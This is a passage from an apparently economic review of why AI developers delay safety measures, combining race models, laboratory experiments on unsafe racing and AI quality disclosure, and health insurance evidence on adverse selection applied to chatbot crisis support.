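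Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever it learns. Suppose, in the same illustration, that news takes two years on average. By their formulas, if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster strikes. Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as that chance rises. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice those at the threshold, two rational firms race forever at most a quarter of the time.

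In this paper's model, faster news that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less risky to carry on until the rival has definitely stopped, which can undermine a plan to stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment and keep to it. If it takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes less than about seven months. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse when trust is low. This qualifies the conclusion that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew from the paper in his newsletter Import AI (2026), that slowing AI will require companies to share information transparently.

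Adopting a safeguard is a smaller step than halting development. A developer can withdraw crisis support if the cost proves ruinous, and the support helps its own users even if no rival follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that stops alone leaves the danger in place. As in the model, though, developers adopting safeguards want to go second, and it is important that rivals see the first one act. Competitors can read about new crisis support or identity checks on launch day, but they may never learn that a developer spent six extra weeks on testing. Delays in learning what a rival has done should therefore be a bigger obstacle for internal measures than for protective or exclusionary ones.

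In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Because the firms can reverse their decisions, the model more closely resembles the choice of a safeguard. A disaster can occur only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that safety research keeps up.

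Pacing, or developing AI no faster than safety research advances, slows profit growth. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both paced. If the risk of disaster from racing is constant, the firms do better by pacing when that risk exceeds 10% a year. Even then, each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and that racing is not stable when it is high. In between, they may race or pace. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can. Secrecy makes pacing harder because the longer a firm can keep a new model in-house, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

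### Warnings that rivals do not believe

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms know how great the danger is. Real developers have to find out, partly by testing their models, and one developer may have evidence that another lacks. The better-informed developer could warn its rival and hope that both will act. But a developer also gains if a false alarm persuades its rival to slow down, so the rival has reason to doubt the warning.

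*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two AI labs that each have a private system for early warning of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The first result is a trap in which both labs, for fear of losing their place in the race, require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning does not lead them to start the project. The second result is that a lab that selects evidence to exaggerate a danger can damage trust in everything the labs share.

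A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rival's suspicion weakens an honest warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a lab always reports a real danger but also gives a false alarm half the time when there is none. Its warning then raises the chance that the danger is real only to 18%, so a rival that would start the safety project once the chance reached 25% does not start it. If the rival can check the evidence well enough to expose 90% of false alarms, a warning that passes the check raises the chance to 69%, and the rival starts the project.

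This fits the model's main lesson about credibility, that a warning is most convincing when rivals are close to being able to verify it themselves. That is a problem for a lab that is far ahead, because it may be the first to see a new danger when its competitors have nothing comparable to test.

Suspicion of exaggeration is particularly unfortunate if tests tend to understate danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests as an estimate of the highest level of danger an AI system can reach. It assumes that a system cannot pass a test for an ability it lacks, so the estimate is a lower bound, and gaps in the tests make it too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*), where *r* is the sensitivity and *d* is how far past the threshold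 the system has gone. With a sensitivity of 1, the tests catch a system half a unit past the threshold 39% of the time, and one that is two units past it 86% of the time. Bova and colleagues name competition between labs as one cause of weak testing, because it can stop labs from building good tests or acting on the results.

An accident might not change much either, although it would be harder to dismiss than a test result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. In this model, a limited disaster may convince the racers that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, but they slow down only if it also changes the payoffs, for example by leading to legal liability or an agreement to share the winner's profits. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

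Developers could delay a protective measure because they doubt the warning behind it, even if all of them would act on proven harm. If a company published evidence that chatbots were failing people in crisis, it would be asking its competitors to spend money, and they might reasonably wonder whether it had chosen the worst cases.

### How many firms compete, and who pays for accidents

The models so far have two firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more competitors, so the technology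 arrives sooner and the risk of disaster is higher. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this shift as happening within a fixed pool of industry resources, so it doesn't depend on new firms bringing in more money.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race even when they expect a net loss from racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms are competing for a $100 billion prize. If both race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each of them $60 billion, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Each loses $5 billion on average. But if one stays out and the chance of disaster falls only to 40%, that firm loses $24 billion on average, so it would rather race. This may help explain why the heads of some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the technology, since common rules could spare them a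 race none of them wants.

In the model, if the first company to act on safety can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The first adopter has the opposite effect in the crisis-support example, where its protective measure draws costly users away from its rival and so rewards the rival for doing nothing. A developer's caution could have either effect, depending on whether its rivals mainly fear losing a race or mainly want to avoid certain users. In both cases the commitment has to be believable, so a promise that the company can quietly drop is not enough.

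Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can then work on both safety and capability. Limiting computing power therefore does not always make a race safer. They suggest that a government might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, partly because it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

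Tsoy takes a more favourable view of competition. In his model, competing firms that build on one supplier's language model generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, because each firm counts the business it takes from its rivals as a gain, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

If five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety-training data halves the cost of accidents, his formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much safety data as the firms would choose jointly. However, competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, which lowers the return on safety. As a result, each of the five aims for about 20% less safety data than each of two firms would in the same market.

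The supplier's incentives are weaker, because it profits from its safety work only through the access fees it negotiates with each firm. The firms might together be willing to pay for more safety work, but each bargains separately. The supplier does earn more from the same work when it has more customers. With enough customers, it may do so much safety work that the firms do none of their own, and total spending can then rise with the number of firms.

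Tsoy's result is compatible with the race models because the costs of an accident fall on different people. In his model, a firm pays for the accidents its own product causes, and there is no prize for being first. In the race models, a disaster hurts everyone, so a careful firm bears the whole cost of its caution but gets only part of the benefit. Competition is therefore more likely to encourage safety measures that prevent a company's own losses, such as better training to avoid bad legal advice, than measures that mainly benefit outsiders.

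### Adding risky users to the models

None of these models lets users choose a developer according to their own risk. In Choi and colleagues' model, the first mover gets a fixed share of the market, and every part of the market is equally profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend only on how advanced each firm's technology is. Firms compete for a prize in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the early-warning model is about two labs and their evidence, and all consumers in Tsoy's model are alike. The models can explain why a developer waits, but they cannot show whether the first developer to act would attract costlier users.

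To account for this sorting, a model needs a term in each developer's payoff for the number of risky users it serves multiplied by the cost of each one. That number depends on both developers' choices. If they adopt a measure together, it stays the same. If one adopts alone, it rises for the adopter when the measure is protective and for the rival when the measure is exclusionary. The results below come from adding this term to the published models, and the original papers do not derive them.

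In the first row of the table, a firm that releases alone earns $26 million and its rival earns $9 million. If the early release also attracts more than its share of risky users, it costs the first firm an average of *S* and saves the rival the same amount. Neither firm wants to release first if *S* is more than $3.5 million, and neither would even match an early release if *S* is more than $8.5 million. Adverse selection would then slow a race to release an unsafe product, but the same penalty for going first also slows the adoption of protective measures.

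Sorting can also lengthen the war of attrition. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, stopping first beats racing forever if news arrives at a rate of at least *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), where *r* is the discount rate, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces them, and *λ* is the disaster rate. The same condition can be applied to a protective measure by treating its adoption as the stop. If arriving risky users reduce the first adopter's profits at an extra rate *σ* until its rival follows, and do not leave afterwards, the numerator becomes *r*(*α* + *σ*). Fudenberg and Koh set *α* at 0.5, so if *σ* were also 0.5, the longest average news delay at which going first is worthwhile would fall from 15 years to 7.5. For an exclusionary measure that removes costly users, *σ* is negative, and going first can be worthwhile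 even when news arrives more slowly.

Learning from a rival would also become less reliable. In the crisis-support example, a developer that adopts alone spends $5,850 a year on risky users, but it would spend only $3,250 if both adopted. A rival that saw the first adopter's costs without knowing where its users had come from would overestimate what crisis support would cost if both offered it. The first adopter could point this out, but its rival would have reason to suspect it of understating the cost, because it would save money if the rival adopted and some of the risky users went back.

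## Laboratory experiments on racing and on hidden quality

Laboratory experiments can test some of the behaviour that these models assume. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs and changes one thing at a time, the cause of any change in behaviour is usually clear. But the participants are individuals who play for small sums in a single session and answer to no board, investors or regulator, so their choices are weak evidence of how an AI company would behave. Two recent experiments use AI as their setting, one about racing and the other about hidden quality. Customers do not sort themselves by private risk in either experiment, so the laboratory evidence on that comes from insurance and lending.

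### Racing against a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online game based on the AI race models. Participants played in pairs as competing companies, and in every round each chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each company earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

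A winner that had made unsafe choices could lose all its earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser ran no such risk, and nobody outside the race could be hurt.

The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people from the second round on. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a plan to test two predictions, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that those more willing to gamble would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither.

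The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its higher rate of unsafe choices is hard to interpret. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The three versions also ran at different times, and 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

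A maximum risk of 90% may have deterred people so little partly because, under the game's rules, a single unsafe round is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses safe. With a 90% maximum, that round carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises average earnings from 59 points to about 99. With a 60% maximum, it raises them to about 103. The incentive to choose unsafe once is therefore almost the same in both versions, because the prize for winning is so large.

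The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. In the clearest finding, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The size of this effect depends on the analysis. For participants who had just chosen safe and were level with their rival, the odds ratio is about 1.9 in the main analysis. It is only 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in an analysis that allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. This second analysis may be too strict, since two rivals who influence each other will also end up with similar records.

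The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers warn against reading these associations as causal, because they controlled the maximum risk but not what the rival did or who was ahead.

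If people do copy a rival's last move, a developer that acts safely might encourage its competitors to do the same, as in some of the race models. But the game has no customers, so choosing the safe option could not attract costly users. Participants also saw each other's choices after every round, so the results are a poorer guide to internal measures.

### Telling good AI systems from bad ones

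A safety measure wins over ordinary users only if they can tell that the product is safer. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose when good and bad AI systems may look alike. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins either way.

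Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants had to estimate how many from experience. The list changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones. Full disclosure added a rating of the data behind each system, which exposed every bad one. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems, on 30 people. The other six combinations of disclosure level and number of bad systems had 50 participants each.

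The table compares no disclosure with partial disclosure. The experiment's design determines the values in the two accuracy columns. The share of decisions handed to AI is for both groups combined, because the difference between them was not statistically significant.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a randomly chosen system | Accuracy of a high-scoring system | Decisions handed to AI | Gain from seeing scores, per ten decisions |
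|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 coins (not significant) |

The scores made little difference to how much people used AI, but they helped people avoid bad systems. With three bad systems, the gain was worth just over one extra correct answer in ten. The scores helped less as bad systems became more common, because a larger share of high-scoring systems were then bad. That share was one in eight with three bad systems in total and three in four with nine.

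Participants also misjudged how many systems were bad. Without disclosure, they overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and they barely improved with practice. Earlier studies suggest that people get 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own. With nine bad systems, participants would therefore have done better to ignore AI, but they still delegated a third of their decisions to it.

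With full disclosure, participants earned 91 more coins per ten decisions, or about three extra correct answers, than those in the same market who saw only names. They handed over only 57.7% of decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. Always using such a system would have earned them about 147 more coins over the whole session. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this, but did not test these explanations.

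The result is moderately encouraging for a first adopter, because even imperfect information moved people from worse systems to better ones. It also shows how important that information is. The invented crisis-support example assumes that each of a developer's 950 ordinary users is worth $4 more once it adopts. If fewer than 750 of them notice the support and believe in it, adoption loses money even when both developers adopt and no risky users move.

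Real users may well respond less than these participants did. Participants earned money at once from a more accurate system, whereas most people will never use a chatbot's crisis support and have little reason to compare it across companies. People in distress may learn about this support by using the chatbot, but everyone else has to rely on the company's claims. The first company to adopt it could then attract the users who cost more to serve without the ordinary users who would help pay for them. The experiment cannot test this, because its AI systems had no owners who could gain or lose customers, and all participants cost the same to serve.

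### Sorting by private risk

Riahi, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette (2010), in *Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab*, created an insurance market in which clients knew their own risk and insurers did not. Each session had four insurers and eight clients and lasted 60 periods. In every period, four of the clients had a 30% chance of losing 200 units of the experiment's currency, and the other four had a 10% chance of losing the same amount. The insurers all offered full cover, and whichever set the lowest premium served everyone who wanted to buy.

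Covering a high-risk client cost an average of 60 units and covering a low-risk client cost 20, so an insurer would break even at a price of 40 if everyone bought. But the researchers designed the participants' rewards so that low-risk clients should pay no more than about 32. In theory, low-risk clients should therefore drop out and leave high-risk clients paying 60.

This happened only in part. The premium settled near 60 in just one of the five sessions, near 40 in three, and near 20 in the other. In all five, low-risk clients bought less often in the second half than in the first, and less often than high-risk clients. But some low-risk clients kept buying at prices above what the cover should have been worth to them, while some high-risk clients turned down cover priced below their expected losses. The mix of customers therefore stayed more balanced than the theory predicts, and the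 insurers roughly broke even. Riahi and colleagues conclude that participants treated the two levels of risk as more alike than they were.

In a second experiment, the insurers could also offer cheaper partial cover. According to Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory, low-risk clients should choose this and leave full cover to high-risk clients. The two groups did not separate this way, and the extra option did not make low-risk clients significantly less likely to go uninsured.

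Other experiments have come closer to the theory. Riahi and colleagues describe a lending experiment by Asparouhova (2006) in which borrowers with different risks chose different contracts when high-risk borrowers were common, although the market did not settle easily when they were rare. In *Contracting Environments and Efficiency in Markets with Hidden Information*, Mimra and Waibel (2025) also found that participants behaved largely as theory predicts, especially in competitive markets where one side's hidden information affects the other side's payoff, as in insurance. Hidden risk can therefore change who buys what even in a simple laboratory market, but the size of the effect varies between experiments.

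Adverse selection might be weaker among AI users, partly because they would have to judge their own risk. Some clients in the insurance experiment chose as though the difference between high and low risk were small, even though they knew which they faced. A chatbot user may not expect ever to be in crisis, while an anxious parent may overestimate the chance that a child will need help. Both mistakes would make the users of a chatbot with crisis support more like everyone else. Such mistakes should matter less for exclusionary measures such as identity checks, because a fraudster knows what he intends to do.

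The insurance experiment also differs from the first adopter's problem. Its clients chose between buying insurance and going without, not between a protective seller and a less protective one. The insurers competed on price and had no reason to wait for a rival to offer cover first.

An experiment closer to the AI case would let several sellers decide in each period whether to add a protection. Buyers would know their own risk and could pay a small fee to switch sellers. In a second version, every buyer would carry the average risk. If sellers waited longer when buyers differed, adverse selection would be the likely cause. Experimenters could then raise the switching fee to test whether sellers wait less when fewer risky buyers move, as the crisis-support example implies.

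## Evidence from health insurance, employment and lending

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but insurers, employers and lenders have dealt with similar problems for decades. Health insurance offers the best evidence because claims records show what each member cost before and after changing plans. Researchers can therefore see whether a generous plan attracts sicker people, loses healthier ones, or just has aging members. Applying findings from these industries to chatbot companies is an inference.

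### A generous plan that closed

In the early 1990s, Harvard University gave its roughly 10,000 employees a choice between a generous preferred provider organization (PPO) plan and several health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which generally give members less choice of doctors.

In 1995, Harvard was facing a deficit and began contributing the same amount to every health plan so that it would spend less on benefits. Employees then had to pay the whole difference in price between plans. The change covered about half of the employees in 1995 and the rest in 1996. Harvard also pressed its insurers to cut their premiums. The HMOs cut theirs by almost $1,000 in 1995, but the PPO's premium stayed the same. The table shows what followed, according to Cutler and Zeckhauser. Amounts are for family cover, in 1996 dollars.

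| Year | PPO premium compared with the average HMO | Extra charge to employees for the PPO | Share of employees in the PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | About $500 higher | $400–$500 | 20% |
| 1994 | Within $100 | About $500 | 20% |
| 1995 | About $1,000 higher | About $1,000 | 15% |
| 1996 | Higher still | Over $2,000 | 9% |

A higher price would drive some people away from any plan, but those who left the PPO tended to be younger and healthier, which is evidence of adverse selection. Members who left in 1995 were 46 years old on average, compared with 51 for those who stayed. The PPO lost money that year because so many healthy members had gone, so it raised its premium for 1996, and more healthy members left. Blue Cross/Blue Shield, which ran the plan, calculated that this second group had been 20% healthier than the average employee in the year before they left. The PPO lost money again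 and would have needed another steep premium increase to break even. Harvard and the insurer closed it within three years of the change in contributions.

Harvard's PPO failed because healthy people left. Cutler and Zeckhauser do not report a rush of sick employees into the plan. A chatbot company that raised its price to pay for crisis support could face a similar problem if enough of its ordinary users moved to cheaper chatbots, even if it attracted no distressed users from its rivals. Harvard's case was unusually abrupt, however, because the extra charge for the PPO quadrupled in two years.

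### Who moves and who stays

The Massachusetts agency whose HMOs kept quiet about their mental health benefits also offered a more generous plan. Its premium was about $2,500 a year higher than the HMOs', but the state paid 90% of the premium for whichever plan an employee chose (85% from 1995), so joining it cost only about $600 extra. About 30% of members belonged to it in the early 1990s and 27% in 1997. The plan survived even though its members were much sicker than those in the HMOs. Cutler and Zeckhauser found 90% more heart attacks among them after adjusting for age and sex.

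This difference in health made the HMOs look more efficient than they were. In *Enrollee Mix, Treatment Intensity, and Cost in Competing Indemnity and HMO Plans*, Altman, Cutler and Zeckhauser examined eight conditions and found that the HMOs treated patients about as intensively as the generous plan did. Roughly half of the HMOs' cost advantage came from having fewer members with these conditions, and nearly all the rest came from paying lower prices for the same treatment.

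Few families changed plans in any one year. Between 1994 and 1995, 1.8% of families in the generous plan left for an HMO, and 0.9% of HMO families went the other way. The families that left the generous plan had spent 32% less than its average but cost 21% more than the average HMO family after they moved, so their move raised average costs in both the generous plan and the HMOs.

Cutler and Zeckhauser concluded from these figures that the generous plan suffered because healthy people left, and that sick people joining was not a significant factor. Families joining from the HMOs came in nearly equal numbers from each quarter of the HMO spending range. But they had spent 53% more than the HMO average, which suggests that a few of them were very expensive. Even a few such arrivals can matter a lot when a small number of people account for most of the spending.

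A longer study of the same agency, *Selection stories* (Cutler, Lincoln and Zeckhauser, 2010), found clearer signs that sick people were moving into generous plans. It used claims from 1994 to 2004 to separate three reasons why a generous plan may have costlier members. Sicker people may move into it. People may also avoid changing plans once they are ill, which Cutler and colleagues call adverse retention. Or most members may never move, so a plan that starts with older members becomes more expensive as they age.

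The first two are hard to tell apart among people already in the generous plan, because both keep sick members there. Among HMO members, the sickest should be the most likely to leave if sick people seek out generous cover, but the least likely if illness makes people stay put.

The sickest were more likely to leave. About 2.5% of HMO families in the top tenth of spending moved to the generous plan each year, compared with about 1.5% of those in the third-lowest tenth. After adjusting for age, sex and past spending, families in the top tenth of spending in the following year were 71% more likely to move than those in the lowest tenth of families with any spending. High past spending had no such effect in this comparison, so people seem to have moved because of the care they expected to need. But some of the later spending could be a result of the move, since the generous plan gave easier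 access to doctors.

Adverse retention was weaker and showed up mainly in moves between HMOs, which people with high spending were less likely to make. Patients in the middle of treatment have good reason to stay with their doctors. If distressed users are similarly attached to their chatbots, only a much better service would draw them away.

Ageing also affected the cost gap between the plans. Members of the generous plan averaged about 42 years old, and HMO members about 32. Because health costs rise faster at older ages, Cutler and colleagues calculated that the gap would grow by 3.5% in a year even if nobody switched plans. A rise in a first adopter's costs could likewise come from changes among its existing users, so it would not prove that risky users had arrived from elsewhere.

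Sorting did limited damage in Massachusetts because the state paid most of the extra cost. NBER's *What Determines Movement Across Health Care Plans?* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a simulation in which 30% of members end up in the generous plan when employees pay 15% of the difference in premiums, and 13% when they pay half. These projections are less certain than the findings on who moved, because everyone in the data paid the same premium for the same plan in a given year. The researchers therefore could not measure how people responded to price and took a figure from other studies.

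### Expensive new drugs in Medicare plans

The closest parallel to a costly new safety measure comes from Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. Private insurers compete for members, who can change plans once a year. *Adverse Selection and Technological Change* (Peterson, 2025) studied what happened to the more generous plans when a wave of very expensive drugs came onto the market.

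The programme's standard cover had a large gap. In 2013, after a member had paid a $325 deductible, the plan paid 75% of drug costs until total spending reached $2,970. Between $2,970 and $6,955, the member paid a larger share, including 47.5% of the price of brand-name drugs. Above $6,955, the member paid 5%. Some plans attracted customers by offering extra cover in the gap.

In 2013 and 2014, US regulators approved 68 new drugs. Two were cures for hepatitis C priced at $84,000 and $94,500, and others treated diabetes and cancer. Drugs approved in the previous year had usually accounted for 1% to 2% of plans' spending, but this share rose to 8% or 9% in 2014 and 2015. Extra cover in the gap became much more valuable to people who might need such drugs. On average, members of plans with this cover paid about $140 less per prescription, and nearly $1,100 less for the most expensive tenth of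 drugs.

Peterson compared two groups of plans from 2010 to 2018. The "high coverage" plans offered gap cover for at least one of the new drugs in 2013 or 2014, and the "low coverage" plans never did. Almost all plans in both groups included the new drugs and required prior approval for at least some of them, so gap cover was the main difference in how they treated these drugs. Costs and premiums in the two groups had followed similar paths before the drugs arrived, so the drugs were the likely cause of any later divergence.

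The drugs raised the average cost per member in high coverage plans by $588 a year relative to the other plans, an increase of about 35%. The high coverage plans' premiums rose by $252 a year, or 52%, and their market share fell by 49%. Between 2013 and 2018, 56% of high coverage plans left the market, compared with 25% of the others.

Only $30 of the $588 came from the high coverage plans paying for more of the new drugs. The other $558 went on older drugs, which suggests that the plans had acquired members who were ill in other ways too.

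The records of people who changed plans support this. By 2016, people switching into high coverage plans were about three times as likely to use the new drugs as people already in those plans, and had cost nearly twice as much in the previous year. Better cover cannot explain the difference in drug use, because both groups had the same kind of cover. As premiums rose, the people who left were increasingly those with low costs. Average costs across the whole market stayed roughly flat, as expected if people were mostly moving between plans.

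The $30 figure suggests that a first adopter could underestimate its expenses. A chatbot company might budget for the staff who answer crisis alerts, then find that most of the extra expense comes from its other services because the users it attracts need more of those too. It is unknown whether distressed chatbot users are costly in several ways at once.

Many of the people who drove the increase in selection had not been unusually expensive before. Peterson measures selection by how closely people's demand for generous cover matched their cost. About 13% of the increase came from rising costs among people who already valued the cover highly, 22% from growing demand among people who were already expensive, and the remaining 65% from people whose demand and costs rose together. A developer that looked only at its current users' costs could therefore misjudge whom a new safety measure would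 attract.

The decline took several years. Premiums rose most in 2016, the first year for which insurers set prices after regulators had approved all the drugs. Peterson also estimates that the market delivered 90% of the possible benefit from high-coverage plans before the new drugs and 57% afterwards, given what people would pay for the plans and what they cost.

The study is Peterson's job market paper, the paper a new economist circulates when applying for jobs, and other researchers may yet revise its conclusions. US health reforms may also have changed the gap at about the same time, but Peterson argues that they either did not affect the high coverage plans, came too early to explain the results, or were too small. Another concern is that the low coverage plans became cheaper when sick people left them, which widened the measured gap. Peterson expects this effect to be small because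 the low coverage plans had many more members. The results also hold in several alternative comparisons.

The study measures the penalty for offering a protection that many rivals lack, but it does not show that insurers wait for one another to offer it. The extra cover applied to whole categories of drugs, and it became more valuable when new drugs arrived in those categories. An AI company that already offered crisis support would be in a similar position if news reports suddenly made distressed users aware of it.

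### Where selection was weak or advantageous

The Medicare drug market as a whole survived. Older people can often predict which medicines they will need, so there was reason to fear that only the sick would buy drug insurance. Pizer, Frakt and Feldman (2008), in *Predicting Risk Selection Following Major Changes in Medicare*, nevertheless forecast that the plans could withstand the adverse selection they would face. More than 22 million people had one of these plans in 2024. Peterson's results are compatible with that forecast, because only the extra cover in some plans became hard to sustain.

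Private insurers in another part of Medicare have benefited from advantageous selection. Older Americans can leave the traditional public programme for a private Medicare Advantage plan. *The impact of the Affordable Care Act (ACA) on favorable risk selection*, a preliminary study, found that new members of these plans tended to be less frail and have fewer illnesses as the reform took effect. The researchers believe insurers were trying harder to recruit healthy people. A company can therefore influence who its customers are, for example through marketing, while offering everyone the same product.

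In other countries, too, sick people do not always choose the most generous plan. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a review of studies, reports that high-risk people are concentrated in the public insurance pools of Australia, Chile and Germany, where premiums do not depend on individual risk. But in China, high-risk migrant workers preferred the scheme with better benefits. The review concludes that selection depends on which differences in risk are not reflected in prices. Chatbot companies charge flat fees, which give risky users no reason to prefer one company over another, so any sorting by risk would have to come from differences in the service.

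### Job protection and rejected borrowers

Research on job protection provides indirect evidence about Levine's argument that the first firm to promise secure jobs attracts the workers other firms want to avoid. Kugler and Saint-Paul (2002), in *How do Firing Costs Affect Worker Flows*, studied American states that adopted rules against unjust dismissal. They used a survey that followed individual workers through the 1980s, which let them compare unemployed job seekers with people moving directly from one job to another.

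In their theory, firms choose whom to dismiss. If firms tend to keep their best workers, unemployed applicants will on average be less productive than employed applicants. Employers can see whether an applicant has a job but not how good he is. When dismissal becomes more expensive, a bad hire costs more, so employers have more reason to avoid the unemployed.

The results fit this theory. The new rules made unemployed people less likely to find work but had little effect on moves between jobs. The estimates held up when Kugler and Saint-Paul adjusted for differences between states and years and for unemployment benefits.

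They also checked cases where losing a job should be a weaker sign of low ability. Unionized firms usually lay off the most recent recruits first, so an unemployed union member is not necessarily a weak worker, and neither is someone whose contract has ended. The harm to unemployed workers was generally smaller in both cases, which supports the idea that employers were taking unemployment as a sign of low ability. A general fall in hiring would not explain this pattern as easily.

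These results do not test Levine's prediction about first adopters, because a state's rules apply to many employers at once and no firm is alone in offering protection. A direct test would compare the quality of a firm's applicants before and after it promised job security that its competitors did not, but no study found so far does this.

The results do suggest that companies might respond to a mandatory protection by excluding some of the people it would cover. Employers who found it harder to dismiss workers became more selective about whom they hired. Similarly, if the law required chatbot companies to provide costly support to every user in crisis, some might try to keep such users from signing up.

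The evidence on lending is weaker still. To measure how much one bank's stricter screening harms other banks, researchers would need to follow rejected applicants from one lender to the next and record who repaid. No study found so far does this. Higher losses at less careful banks would not be enough to show the harm, because those banks would also approve more bad borrowers who had never applied elsewhere. The lending studies therefore provide no measured rate of rejected customers moving between lenders that AI developers could use, even as a rough guide.

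### What the remedies did

Massachusetts kept its generous plan mainly by paying a fixed percentage of every premium, which gave the most expensive plan the largest subsidy. It also reduced the plan's costs directly by hiring a specialist company in 1994 to manage mental health and substance abuse care for members of the generous plan and a new PPO. Spending on mental health fell from $25 million to $10 million a year. Cutler and Zeckhauser do not report whether patients fared as well as before, so the saving may have come partly from giving less care.

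Another remedy is to require every insurer to offer the same minimum benefits, so that none has to worry about being the first to offer them. But insurers can still differ in whatever the rule leaves out. Medicare drug plans all had to provide at least the standard benefit, and the sorting that Peterson measured came from the extra coverage that some plans added.

These differences can look small on paper. A comparison of Massachusetts's 1996 health plans found that benefits in the most generous plan were worth 1.3% more than those in the least generous, yet the most generous plan's premium was 40% higher than the next most expensive plan's. The comparison covered the benefits each plan promised, but not how tightly each plan controlled members' use of them. Similarly, two chatbot companies could both meet a rule requiring crisis support, while one made it much easier to reach a person.

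Risk adjustment gives insurers more money for members who are likely to be expensive, so it works only if it predicts costs well. In Peterson's study, the high-coverage plans' average costs rose by $588 per member before risk adjustment and by $563 after it, so the formula offset only about 4% of the increase. Peterson suggests that the formula may have been out of date or missed differences between people with the same risk score.

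Carey (2017), in *Technological Change and Risk Adjustment*, shows how insurers can exploit an outdated payment formula. New drugs and cheap generic copies change the cost of treating an illness, but the payment insurers receive for patients who have it may stay the same. Some diagnoses then become profitable and others unprofitable. Carey found that Medicare drug plans offered better benefits for drugs that treated the profitable diagnoses. A developer that received a fixed payment for each user in crisis might similarly welcome those who needed only a helpline number and discourage those who needed hours of staff time.

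Reinsurance pays part of the bill for the most expensive members. In Medicare's drug programme, the government paid 80% of costs above the upper threshold. After the new drugs arrived, these payments to the high-coverage plans rose by $192 per member a year, about a third of the increase in the plans' costs. This was too little to prevent the decline, but the decline would probably have been worse without it.

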